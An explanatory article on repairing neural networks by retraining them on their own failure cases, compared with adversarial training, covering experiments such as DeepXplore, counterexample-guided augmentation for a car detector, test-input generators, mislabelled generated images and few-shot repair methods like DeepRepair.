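# Repairing neural networks by training on their own failures, compared with adversarial training

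## What does it mean to repair a neural network with data?

Data-based repair corrects a trained neural network's errors by training it again on examples it gets wrong. A neural network is a computer program whose outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers have two main ways to repair one with data. They can collect or generate inputs on which the network has failed, label them with the correct answers and add them to the training data. They can also use adversarial training, in which a search procedure looks for new inputs that cause errors at each step of training, within fixed limits. The main difficulty with both methods is showing that the repaired network will also do better on inputs nobody has tried yet.

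### Loss, weights and code

A training example pairs an input with the output it should produce: a photograph of a road sign, say, with the label "stop". For each example a formula computes the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct one. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training procedure then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

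$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the average loss over a batch of examples and $\eta$ for the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so rare situations have little effect on the weights. If only ten of 100,000 training photographs show a stop sign against a low sun, the network can mislabel all ten and still reach a low average loss.

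A programmer who finds such an error in ordinary software looks for the faulty line, but a network usually doesn't have one. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which presents a system for testing networks, points out that developers influence a network's rules only indirectly, through the training data, the features and the architecture. It also reports that in most of the systems tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the network's units. The same code runs whether the answer is right or wrong, so there is no stop-sign branch to patch. A programmer could change a weight by hand, but that weight also affects the outputs for many other inputs.

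That leaves training again, in one of two forms. Retraining from scratch sets the weights back to random starting values and trains on the old and new examples together. Pei and colleagues put the time for this at up to seven days on one graphics processor for VGG-16, a large image network of the time. Fine-tuning continues training from the network's existing weights, usually for much less time. But if the new data consist only of failures, the loss does not penalise new errors on examples the network used to get right, so engineers often mix original examples back in. Researchers tend to call both procedures "retraining", which matters when comparing results across papers.

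### Failure cases and their correct answers

A failure case is an input on which the network's output is wrong by a stated standard, together with the correct output. The standard may be a label on a photograph or, for a language model, a written policy on which requests to refuse. Training requires the correct output because the loss measures how far the network's output is from it.

Someone or something has to supply that output. People can do it, but slowly, and for some tasks badly. Even a security professional has trouble judging whether a program is malicious without running it. Often the label can be taken from existing data instead. If an engineer makes a failure case by slightly altering a labelled photograph (the seed), the seed's label still applies, provided that the alteration was too small to change what the picture shows. Where the seed was unknown, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020),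 in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, copied the label of the closest original image. This gave the right label 98.29% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, because the attack had made only small changes. None of the existing labels is right for images that look like random noise, though a network may still label them with high confidence. Thakur and colleagues suggest giving these images a class of their own.

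Pei and colleagues took the majority answer of several networks as correct. If every network makes the same mistake, the method finds no error. They thought this unlikely because different teams usually build and train their networks independently. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) give some reason to doubt this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They crafted inputs to fool one digit classifier and fed them to others, which got between 2% and 87% of them wrong, depending on the pair. Shared errors are evidently common between some networks and rare between others, so the reliability of the majority answer depends on how much the networks' errors differ.

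### The two methods on one road sign

Suppose a car's network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sun is low behind it. In error-driven augmentation, engineers start from the misclassified photograph and produce similar images with other stop signs, other angles, and stronger or weaker glare. They keep the images that the network gets wrong, label them "stop", add them to the training data and train the network again. The variations may be large and plainly visible, as long as a person would still call the sign a stop sign.

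Adversarial training does not require an observed accident. Its designers first choose a perturbation set, the changes to an input that should not change the correct output, such as making each pixel very slightly lighter or darker. For each stop sign in training, a search looks in this set for the change that most increases the current network's loss. The update then uses the altered image, so that training lowers the worst loss the search can find. The search runs again at every update because the weights have changed. This procedure does not target glare from a low sun, and if glare lies outside the perturbation set, the network may become very robust to tiny pixel changes but still misread the sign at dusk.

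### From face detectors to software testing

Training on a system's own mistakes is older than the current generation of networks. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection*, could gather pictures of faces, but non-faces included almost any patch of any image. They began with a small set of non-faces, ran the detector on random images, added its false alarms to the training data and trained again. They expected further training on the misclassified patterns to easily correct both false alarms and missed faces. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, applied the same loop to a neural network that read the pixels directly. Their source images were scenery without people, so every detection was an error and could be labelled a non-face without anyone checking it. A typical run selected about 8,000 training examples from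 more than 146 million available patches.

The technique became known as hard negative mining. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) reports that practitioners who used it with neural networks usually ran the loop only once and had no proof that it would converge. The paper's version selects the image regions with the highest loss at every update. Like adversarial training, it uses the current network to choose examples, but it takes them from existing images without altering them.

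Szegedy and colleagues constructed hard inputs instead of selecting them. They used optimisation to find the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, called the results adversarial examples, and noted the connection to hard negative mining. They also trained on these examples, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones and mixed it into the training data. Test error fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with dropout, another standard way to reduce overfitting. The gain over dropout was slight and appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of the network's inner layers as well as for its inputs. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy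 (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a much faster way to construct adversarial examples and again lowered test error on MNIST.

In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues borrowed differential testing from software engineering, where a tester runs several programs built for the same job and treats any disagreement as a sign of a bug. Their search altered inputs to make networks disagree while maximizing neuron coverage, their measure of how many units the inputs activate. In one case, slightly darkening a road image made a steering network turn right, into the guardrail, instead of left. They then added 100 error-inducing inputs to the 60,000 MNIST training images and trained three small networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

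It is a modest experiment on an easy dataset, and its rationale rests partly on neuron coverage. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) notes that later research found neuron coverage inadequate as a guide to good tests. The accuracy gain may still be real, but neuron coverage probably doesn't explain it.

### Five tests of a repair

Most of these early results concern ordinary test images. An engineer who claims to have repaired a network could mean several other things, so it helps to distinguish five tests. They are ordered from the data most similar to the repair data to the least similar, which is roughly the order of difficulty.

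1. The failures used in training. Does the network now label those same low-sun photographs correctly?
2. Held-out failures from the same generator. Does it get right other low-sun pictures, made in the same way but kept out of training?
3. Failures found by searching the repaired network again. If the search starts over against the new weights, how often does it succeed?
4. Ordinary test data. Has accuracy on everyday road signs risen, held or fallen?
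5. Conditions or attack types absent from training, such as snow, a dirty lens or a different search method.

A network that handles the failures it was trained on may have done little more than memorize them. Sung and Poggio's classifier reached zero error on its 47,316 training patterns, which included false alarms, but it found 79.9% of the faces in a set of 23 new images of mixed quality.

Testing on held-out failures can rule out pure memorisation, but those failures were generated against the old network, so the test doesn't show whether the generator can still fool the repaired one. Thakur and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer, and retrained the network with 50,000 of the resulting images. The retrained network scored 90.13% on 10,000 held-out DeepFool images. When they ran DeepFool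 again on the new weights, it fooled the network 99% of the time, the same rate as before the repair. Retraining had moved the boundary between the classes, but an attack that can compute gradients on the new weights can find the new boundary.

DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so the 99% alone does not show whether it had to alter the images more than before. Simpler attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size, dropped from 92.82% to 44.72%, and that of an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image dropped from 82% to 13%.

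A network can also withstand a renewed search and still be inaccurate on ordinary images. A network that answered "stop" to every sign would defeat any search for misread stop signs but misread every other sign. Networks also commonly do well on ordinary images and fail the search. The network that DeepFool still fooled 99% of the time scored 92.02% on ordinary images, close to its original 92.37%. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that ordinary test data miss the problem because adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In their digit experiments, the networks still got about half the images right when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but crafted changes many times smaller brought accuracy to zero.

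Ordinary test data usually come from the same source as the training data, but deployed inputs often do not. Xiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Repairing Failure-inducing Inputs with Input Reflection*, give the example of a car camera whose images are brighter or blurrier than anything in the training set. They argue that the network's architecture and the finite training data limit how much retraining can help with such inputs. Their tool leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the problem input with a similar training image.

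Resistance to one kind of change also does not reliably carry over to another. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Conversely, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made networks substantially more robust to everyday disturbances. A repair can therefore fail a renewed search for failures and still help in new conditions, so passing a later one of the five tests does not imply passing the earlier ones.

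### Clean, robust and corruption accuracy

Three measures recur in the experiments. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change in the perturbation set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image networks, define a successful attack on an input $x$ with correct label $y$ as a change $\delta$ such that

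$$\arg\max_{c} f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta \in \Delta$$

where $f(\cdot)_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and $\Delta$ is the perturbation set. Robust accuracy counts the inputs for which no such $\delta$ exists. For CIFAR-10 the ranking's most common choice of $\Delta$ lets each colour value move by at most 8/255 of its range.

Nobody can try every change in that set, and computing the exact robust accuracy is intractable in general. Researchers therefore attack the network and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. A standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss in small steps while staying inside the set. Because an attack can miss failures, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little without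 its perturbation set and attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the previous ones failed to break. In 2021 the top network on its CIFAR-10 list had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack.

Corruption accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by noise, blur, weather and similar changes, averaged over types and severities. These changes are usually visible and are not optimised against the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known collection, ImageNet-C, from a large set of everyday photographs. A high score on ImageNet-C is evidence that a network can handle new conditions only if its training data did not contain the same corruptions.

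## How does a network's error become training data?

Error-driven augmentation needs hundreds or thousands of failure cases with correct labels, and engineers can rarely wait for a network to make that many mistakes in use. They usually write a generator instead, a program that produces new inputs on demand. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, did this for squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in road images for autonomous driving. Their procedure is a loop:

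1. Choose a space of meaningful changes, such as where the cars stand and how bright the picture is.
2. Sample a point from that space.
3. Render the point as an image.
4. Read the correct label off the settings that produced the image.
5. Run the network on the image.
6. If the output is wrong, keep the image and record its settings.
7. Once there are enough failures, add them to the training data and train again.
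8. Search the retrained network for new failures.

### A road scene in fourteen numbers

The generator pastes pictures of cars onto pictures of roads. It has 35 backgrounds, including deserts, forests and freeways, and 36 car models, photographed from the front or from behind. Fourteen numbers describe each image. One selects the background, three select the car models, six set the sideways position and distance of up to three cars, and four set brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. For each background, a person first marks the stretch of road where cars may stand and sets how large a car should look at the near and far ends of that stretch. The generator calculates the sizes in between.

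Almost any combination of these settings gives a picture that a person would accept as a road with cars on it, which would not be true if the search changed pixels freely. But the search can only find failures that the fourteen numbers can express. It will miss any trouble the detector has with rain, or with a car half hidden behind a lorry.

Labelling costs nothing, because the program that placed a car knows exactly where the car is. The detector's output is a set of boxes, and a box $A$ counts as a correct detection of a car with true box $B$ if the two overlap enough:

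$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} > 0.5$$

Dreossi and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the detector's precision or recall fell below 0.75. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. Each image had at most three cars, so missing one was enough to make the image a failure.

They trained the detector on 1,500 randomly generated images and tested it on 750 others. Its precision was 0.985 and its recall 0.984, so an engineer who looked only at ordinary test images would have found few errors to repair.

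### Choosing where to search

The simplest way to look for failures is to sample the fourteen numbers at random, but random points tend to clump in some places and leave gaps in others. Dreossi and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly than random ones. Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly adjusts the probabilities it samples from, so that later samples concentrate where earlier ones produced failures. The last method samples at random but requires every failure to lie at least 0.5 from the others, where the distance between two images $m$ and $m'$ is

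$$d(m,m') = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}[m_i\neq m'_i] + \lVert m_{5:14}-m'_{5:14}\rVert$$

The sum adds 1 for each difference in background or car model, and the second term is the ordinary distance between the remaining ten settings. Two images with different backgrounds are at least 1 apart, so the rule only excludes near-duplicates, which are images of the same cars on the same road with slightly different positions or lighting.

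*VERIFAI* (2019), which describes a toolkit with this kind of augmentation, divides samplers into passive and active. Passive samplers, such as random and Halton sampling, do not use earlier results, and the failures they find are varied. Active samplers, such as cross-entropy, use earlier results to find failures efficiently, but those failures tend to be similar. Variety probably matters for repair. *VLAMotor* (2026), which applies a similar loop to networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions, offers the intuition that retraining helps more when the added data cover more kinds of failure.

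The methods that produced more varied failures also took longer in the car experiment. Finding one failure of the original detector took 30 seconds on average with random sampling, 55 seconds with the distance rule and 92 seconds with the Halton sequence.

### Error tables

Whenever the search finds a failure, it adds a row to what Dreossi and colleagues call an error table. A row might record a Toyota in a tunnel, along with the brightness and the car's position. Some columns are settings the sampler controls directly. Others describe the picture in terms a person would use, such as the colour of the cars or which way they face. The table is meant to explain the failures and help find more.

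In a table of 500 of the detector's failures, the most frequent combination was a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it. The researchers concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But the combination appeared only 13 times, and to support this explanation the researchers would also need to count how often it appeared in images that the detector got right.

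Their analysis of the numerical settings is also hard to interpret. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. If failures occur at every value of a setting, that setting probably has little to do with them, so the researchers explain that a large value in this direction marks a setting the detector is insensitive to. But they then report large values for the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44) and conclude that the detector is sensitive to all three.

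The table was a good guide to further search. The most common car models among the failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the researchers used the table to narrow the space they sampled from, 10,000 samples gave 329 failures. The same number of samples gave 287 failures with the Halton sequence, 103 with random sampling and 96 with the distance rule.

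### Retraining on the failures

For each of the four sampling methods, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 failures of the original detector. They added half to the 1,500 training images and kept the other half for testing. As a baseline, they used ordinary augmentation, which altered half of the training images by cropping, flipping and blurring them, regardless of the detector's errors. The scores below are averages over five experiments. The mixed test set contains equal numbers of failures from all four methods.

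| Training data | Precision, random failures | Recall, random failures | Precision, mixed failures | Recall, mixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.617 | 0.743 | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| With ordinary augmentation | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| With random failures | 0.763 | 0.867 | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| With Halton failures | 0.792 | 0.867 | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| With cross-entropy failures | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
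| With distance-rule failures | 0.752 | 0.864 | 0.767 | 0.882 |

Training on failures helped more than ordinary augmentation in nearly every comparison. The exception was cross-entropy sampling, which raised precision about as much as the Halton sequence but left recall below the baseline on both of these test sets. Choosing images from the error table reduced the amount of data needed. With 250 images chosen this way, the retrained detector reached 0.766 precision and 0.881 recall on the mixed failures, almost the same as with 750 random images.

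Part of each gain comes from how the researchers picked the test images. They kept images that the original detector got wrong, so a detector with different weights would probably do better on them even if it were no better overall. The baseline, a detector trained with ordinary augmentation, largely corrects for this because it also has new weights and was tested on the same images. Adding random failures raised precision by about 7 points and recall by about 6 over that baseline.

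The baseline doesn't show whether the failures themselves were responsible, because ordinary augmentation reused the same 1,500 scenes while error-driven augmentation added 750 new ones. A comparison with a detector trained on 750 extra scenes picked without regard to errors is missing. Pei and colleagues ran a control of this kind in their digit experiment and still found a small advantage for failures. Dreossi and colleagues also didn't compare their method with adversarial training, so their results don't show which of the two an engineer should choose.

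### Searching the repaired detector again

All the failures in the table above came from searching the original detector. To see whether the generator could still find failures in a repaired detector, Dreossi and colleagues repeated the loop with random sampling. In each round they tried adding failures equal to 8, 17, 35 and 50% of the training set, then searched the detector with the best scores again. Each cell below gives precision and then recall for one round's best detector.

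| Detector | Original test set | Failures from search 1 | Failures from search 2 | Failures from search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 / 0.984 | 0.696 / 0.798 | | |
| After repair 1 | 0.988 / 0.991 | 0.820 / 0.922 | 0.592 / 0.841 | |
| After repair 2 | 0.990 / 0.994 | 0.865 / 0.934 | 0.822 / 0.919 | 0.531 / 0.702 |
| After repair 3 | 0.997 / 0.997 | 0.838 / 0.912 | 0.810 / 0.904 | 0.879 / 0.947 |

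The first repair raised precision on held-out failures from 0.696 to 0.820. A new search of the repaired detector then found new failures, on which its precision was only 0.592. The same happened after the second repair, with precision of 0.531 on the new set. Testing only on the held-out failures would have missed these new failures both times.

The new failures became harder to find. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They offer the growing search time as an informal measure of confidence in the detector. This is reasonable within the generator's own space, because a random search takes longer when failures are rarer. But search time also depends on the sampler. The error table had already tripled the number of failures per sample on the original detector, and a search guided by it might have finished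 the fourth round much sooner. The researchers also don't report what the fourth search had found when they stopped it, so their results don't show that the third repair removed the remaining failures.

Retraining didn't hurt performance on the original test set, where the best detector of each round did better than the best of the round before. Three of the twelve retrained detectors had slightly lower precision than the original, by at most 0.002, and all twelve had higher recall. Scores on old failures were less stable. The best detector after the third repair did slightly worse on failures from the first two searches than the best detector after the second. The version trained with 35% new failures had a precision of 0.727 on the first set of failures, not far above the original detector's 0.696.

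All of these training and test images came from one program that pastes cars onto backgrounds. The researchers used a single program so that differences between image sources would not affect the results. The experiment therefore did not cover real photographs, where a detector may meet conditions that the program cannot draw.

### How many failures to add

The best share of new failures in the car experiment was 17% in the first and third rounds and 50% in the second, so adding more did not always help. If the training set has a fixed size, each added failure also replaces another example. Fremont (2020) tested this trade-off with squeezeDet in *Scenic*. Scenic is a programming language for describing a kind of scene, such as one car partly hiding another. A program then samples scenes that fit the description.

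Fremont started with 5,000 road images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and replaced 250 of them with game images of partly hidden cars, without checking whether the network failed on each one. Over eight training runs, average precision on new images of partly hidden cars rose from 62.8 to 68.9%. Recall rose from 65.7 to 67.3%, which is less than the variation between runs. On the original kind of image, both measures changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. However, the test images of hidden cars came from the same short program as the training images, so they tested the network only on new examples of a familiar kind.

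*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) tested networks on tasks small enough to check every possible input. One network, which had to count repeated symbols in short sequences, failed on 42 of 335,922 inputs. In all 42, one symbol appeared six or seven times. The researchers increased the share of such sequences in the training data and trained five networks from different random starting weights. None of the five made an error on any input. However, a larger share can do damage.

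The same approach went badly on a sorting task with 19,530 possible inputs. When hard sequences made up 45% of the training mixture, every network learned to handle sequences of one symbol repeated six times, but the total number of failures rose. The researchers think repeated hard examples had replaced distinct ordinary ones, so the networks saw less of the task. A later mixture with 30% hard examples produced one error-free network, but another network trained on the same mixture from different starting weights made 68 errors. At 50%, every network made errors. The one success came from about 30 exploratory runs, and the researchers do not count it as a reliable repair.

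Nobody can test every input to a car detector or a language model, so this kind of damage would show up only if the test data happened to include the affected inputs. The sorting result is a good reason to keep varied ordinary examples in the mixture and to repeat the training from several starting points.

### What different generators can reach

To build a scene generator like the one for cars, someone must decide in advance which properties matter and write a program that can vary them. Software testers have developed several other kinds of generator that need less preparation.

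Many test generators start from a seed image and change its pixels. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, can brighten the whole image, cover part of it with a small patch or alter random squares. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that such methods stay close to their seeds and can leave large regions of valid inputs untested. Cameras also rarely produce these exact corruptions, so the failures are more relevant to security than to everyday use.

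DeepHunter, a coverage-guided search tool, changes an image's pixels, brightness and geometry, and favours changes that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive. It can therefore accumulate larger changes than a search that looks only for the nearest error, but it still begins from existing images. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues ran it on 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025). DeepHunter found at least one failure for 34% of the photographs, but only 2.3% of the images it generated caused an error, and it needed about 18 minutes per image.

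A generator can alter a simple shape by changing its outline instead of editing pixels directly. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into an outline with movable control points, shifts the points and redraws the digit, and the results look like plausible handwriting. Riccio and Tonella could not find a comparable description for complex photographs, so they could not use DeepJanus on them.

Generative models can produce the images that differ most from existing ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE), for instance, consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. Once the VAE has been trained on many images, small changes to the latent vector can alter the style, pose or colour of the decoded image. A tester can search over latent vectors for images that the classifier gets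 wrong.

Speth, Jasper and colleagues did this for German traffic signs in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*. Their VAE also takes a class label, so the tester can request a stop sign and vary everything else. They ran PGD on the latent vector instead of on the pixels. Random latent vectors fooled the classifier about 8% of the time, while the search fooled it 76% of the time, at about 5 milliseconds per image. The search succeeded on 99.9% of attempts for "Bicycles Crossing", but only 15.8% for "Stop" and 2.6% for "No Entry". Engineers can inspect clusters of failures in the latent space for shared properties, much as they would use an error table.

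A generative model can only produce the kinds of images it has learned to produce. When Speth and colleagues tried CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, every reconstructed image was blurred and they had to abandon testing a classifier. Even with traffic signs, latent vectors far from the centre of the latent space raised the failure rate but could decode into unrealistic images. A high failure rate is therefore weak evidence that the generated images expose real weaknesses in the classifier.

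### When the failure is in the label

An image can count as a failure when the network has done nothing wrong, because most generators keep the seed image's label even if it no longer fits the changed image. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A generator can produce an invalid image, such as a smear that shows no digit. It can also produce a valid image that needs a different label, for example by changing a 5 until people read it as a 1.

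When Mzoughi and colleagues compared four image generators, the one with the highest failure rate on ImageNet had produced invalid images. This generator, SinVAD, had a failure rate of 100%, and the next highest rate was 42.6%. SinVAD uses a VAE, which could not model such detailed photographs, and some of its images were black. It scored 0.94 on a scale of visual difference from the original photographs, while the other three scored between 0.22 and 0.44. Across the study, generators that caused more errors tended to produce less natural images. However, the scale measures only how different two images look, and the researchers did not ask people whether the labels were still right.

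In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched for failures starting from 25 variations of a latent vector. In each of up to 250 rounds, the search kept the ten that brought the classifier closest to an error, then recombined and altered them. Two people then looked at each failure and said what it showed. The table gives the counts for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, when the search made relatively small changes.

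| Images | Failures found | Valid according to both people | Valid and label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| House numbers | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 71 | 70 | 65 |

Of the 78 apparent failures on CIFAR-10, only 29 would have made sound training examples. On house numbers, larger changes raised the number of failures found from 66 to 95, but only 4 had correct labels, down from 15. The best generator also depends on the images. On handwritten digits with larger changes, a generative adversarial network, whose image generator learns by trying to fool a second network, gave 42 usable failures, while the diffusion model gave 12. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial network gave 5 and the diffusion model gave 37.

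The loss function explains why a wrong label is harmful. Suppose the generator has turned a 5 into a 1, and the network correctly gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.01. With the old label, the loss is 4.6 instead of 0.1. For a standard classifier, the derivative of the loss with respect to the labelled class's score $z_y$ (the network's output before conversion to a probability) is

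$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of that class. This comes to −0.99 for the wrong label and −0.1 for the right one. The mislabelled image therefore pushes the labelled score upwards about ten times as hard as a correctly labelled copy would, and it pushes the network towards calling a 1 a 5. Black images have a different effect. If they all carry the label "pizza", the network learns to associate darkness with pizza. If they carry many labels, it cannot satisfy all of them, and training effort goes to waste.

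Searching for failures makes the problem worse, because it selects images for which the network's output differs from the label. If a generator makes 1,000 images and accidentally changes the class of 20, a good network will classify those 20 correctly, but they will all count as failures because their labels are wrong. If the network also misclassifies 1% of the other 980, there will be about ten real failures, and two thirds of the new training data will be mislabelled. As repairs reduce the number of real failures, mislabelled images make up a larger share of the total. Riccio and Tonella, Maryam and colleagues, and Mzoughi and colleagues studied generators as testing tools and did not retrain networks on the images, so they did not measure how much such labels would reduce accuracy.

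Automatic filters offer limited protection against invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that use a VAE trained on the same data as the classifier and reject images that the VAE reconstructs poorly. The filters agreed with people about which images were valid 78% of the time. They rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's altered digits, mostly because the backgrounds were no longer fully black, although people could still read the digits. They accepted all of SinVAD's ImageNet pictures, but when the two human assessors agreed about a picture, they judged it valid only 60% of the time.

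More importantly, such filters check whether an image resembles the training data but cannot check its label. People considered 90% of SinVAD's house numbers valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Across all five generators in the study, 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. An engineer who retrains on images from a generative model therefore needs people to check the labels, at least on a sample large enough to estimate the error rate. The car generator avoids most of this work because it calculates each label from the scene it draws and checks that the cars are visible.

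## What can be done with only a few observed failures?

The scene generator for the car detector could produce hundreds of failures because someone had already specified what might vary on a road. Engineers who run a deployed system often have far fewer failures, perhaps a few dozen misread photographs or a single message that got past a chatbot's safety filter, and no program that can produce more. If they train on those few examples repeatedly, the network may memorize the particular images or wording and still fail on similar cases.

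The usual remedy is to guess what caused the failures, then make many new examples that keep the suspected cause and vary everything else. This is worth the effort only if training on the new examples works better than repeating the old ones. It should also work better than ordinary augmentation, which takes less work because it doesn't use the failures.

### Mixing image operations

Ren, Yu and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020), started from 1,000 failures of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Their method builds on AugMix, which puts each training image through several operations and blends the results. They used three operations: stretching the contrast, rotating the image and solarising it, which inverts its bright pixels. With the four combinations of these, they had seven. An augmented image is a weighted sum

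$$\hat I=\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,O_i(I)$$

where $O_i(I)$ is the image after operation $i$ and $w_i$ is that operation's share of the mixture. AugMix draws the shares at random. Few-shot guided mixing uses the failures to decide which shares to draw:

1. For each failure, find the shares that let the existing network classify the mixed image correctly.
2. Fit a probability distribution to the 1,000 sets of shares.
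3. For each training image, draw two sets of shares from this distribution and make two augmented copies.
4. Fine-tune the network with a loss that penalises wrong answers on the original image and disagreement between the answers on the three versions.

The first step searches for mixtures that turn a failed image into one the network already classifies correctly. This is an odd choice, because those mixtures need not resemble the change that caused the failure.

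For the test, Ren and colleagues altered the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a random mixture of the same seven operations and kept the ones the network got wrong. They used 1,000 of these for the repair and the rest as held-out failures. The table gives accuracy on the held-out failures, averaged over ten runs.

| Repair method | Trained on failures only | Trained on failures and original images |
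|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| AugMix | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Few-shot guided mixing | 26.9% | 27.2% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so plain fine-tuning taught the network very little that it could use on similar images. Mixing helped considerably more. But engineers usually keep the original images in the training data, and in that setting the guidance from the failures added only 0.9 percentage points to AugMix's accuracy. Even the best version got almost three quarters of the held-out failures wrong. The researchers measured accuracy only on altered images, so the experiment doesn't show how the repair affected clean accuracy.

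### Borrowing the look of a failure

A fixed list of operations can't imitate every fault that a camera or the weather produces. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020), by a team that overlaps with Ren's, therefore copies faults from the observed failures. It uses style transfer, which redraws one image with the colours and textures of another while keeping the first image's objects. If a network misreads a truck in fog, style transfer can give a training picture of a dog a similar haze. The method copies only the failed image's appearance, so the new picture keeps the label "dog".

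Using every failure as a style reference would take too long. DeepRepair sorts the failures into five clusters of similar images and samples references from them. The formula favours images near the centre of their cluster:

$$P_j \propto 1-\frac{d_j}{\sum_k d_k}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance of image $j$ from the centre, and the sum covers the whole cluster. This preference is tiny in a cluster of 200 images, where an image at twice the average distance from the centre is only about 0.5% less likely to be chosen than one at the average distance. If the clustering helps, it is probably because it makes the references more varied.

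DeepRepair adds the five resulting style operations to nine ordinary ones, such as rotating and shifting the image, and applies them in chains of up to three. A style operation can appear only at the start of a chain, partly because style transfer is slow. The rest of the procedure follows AugMix, including its penalty for differences between the network's predictions on different versions of an image.

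Yu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 15 of the corruption types that Hendrycks and Dietterich collected, including fog, snow, blur and several kinds of noise. They applied each type to the test images at five severities. For each type, they repaired the network with 1,000 of its failures and tested it on the rest, which numbered between 3,614 and 27,218. The baselines used the same 1,000 failures and the original training images.

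The benefit depended heavily on the network. For AllConvNet, the simplest of the three architectures, accuracy on held-out failures averaged 55.2% across the 15 types, against 38.6% with AugMix. For DenseNet, the averages were 63.7% and 56.9%. For WideResNet, the two methods had nearly equal averages, and AugMix did better on more than half of the types. When the researchers picked style references at random instead of by cluster, the averages fell by 1 to 3 points. Clean accuracy rose for DenseNet and WideResNet and did not fall for AllConvNet.

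The held-out images in this experiment share some photographs with the repair set. Each photograph appears at five severities, and the researchers picked the 1,000 repair images at random from all the failures, so the same photograph can be in the repair set at one severity and in the test set at another. This probably helped the baselines more than DeepRepair, because the baselines trained on the failures themselves, while DeepRepair's algorithm trains on restyled images from the original training set.

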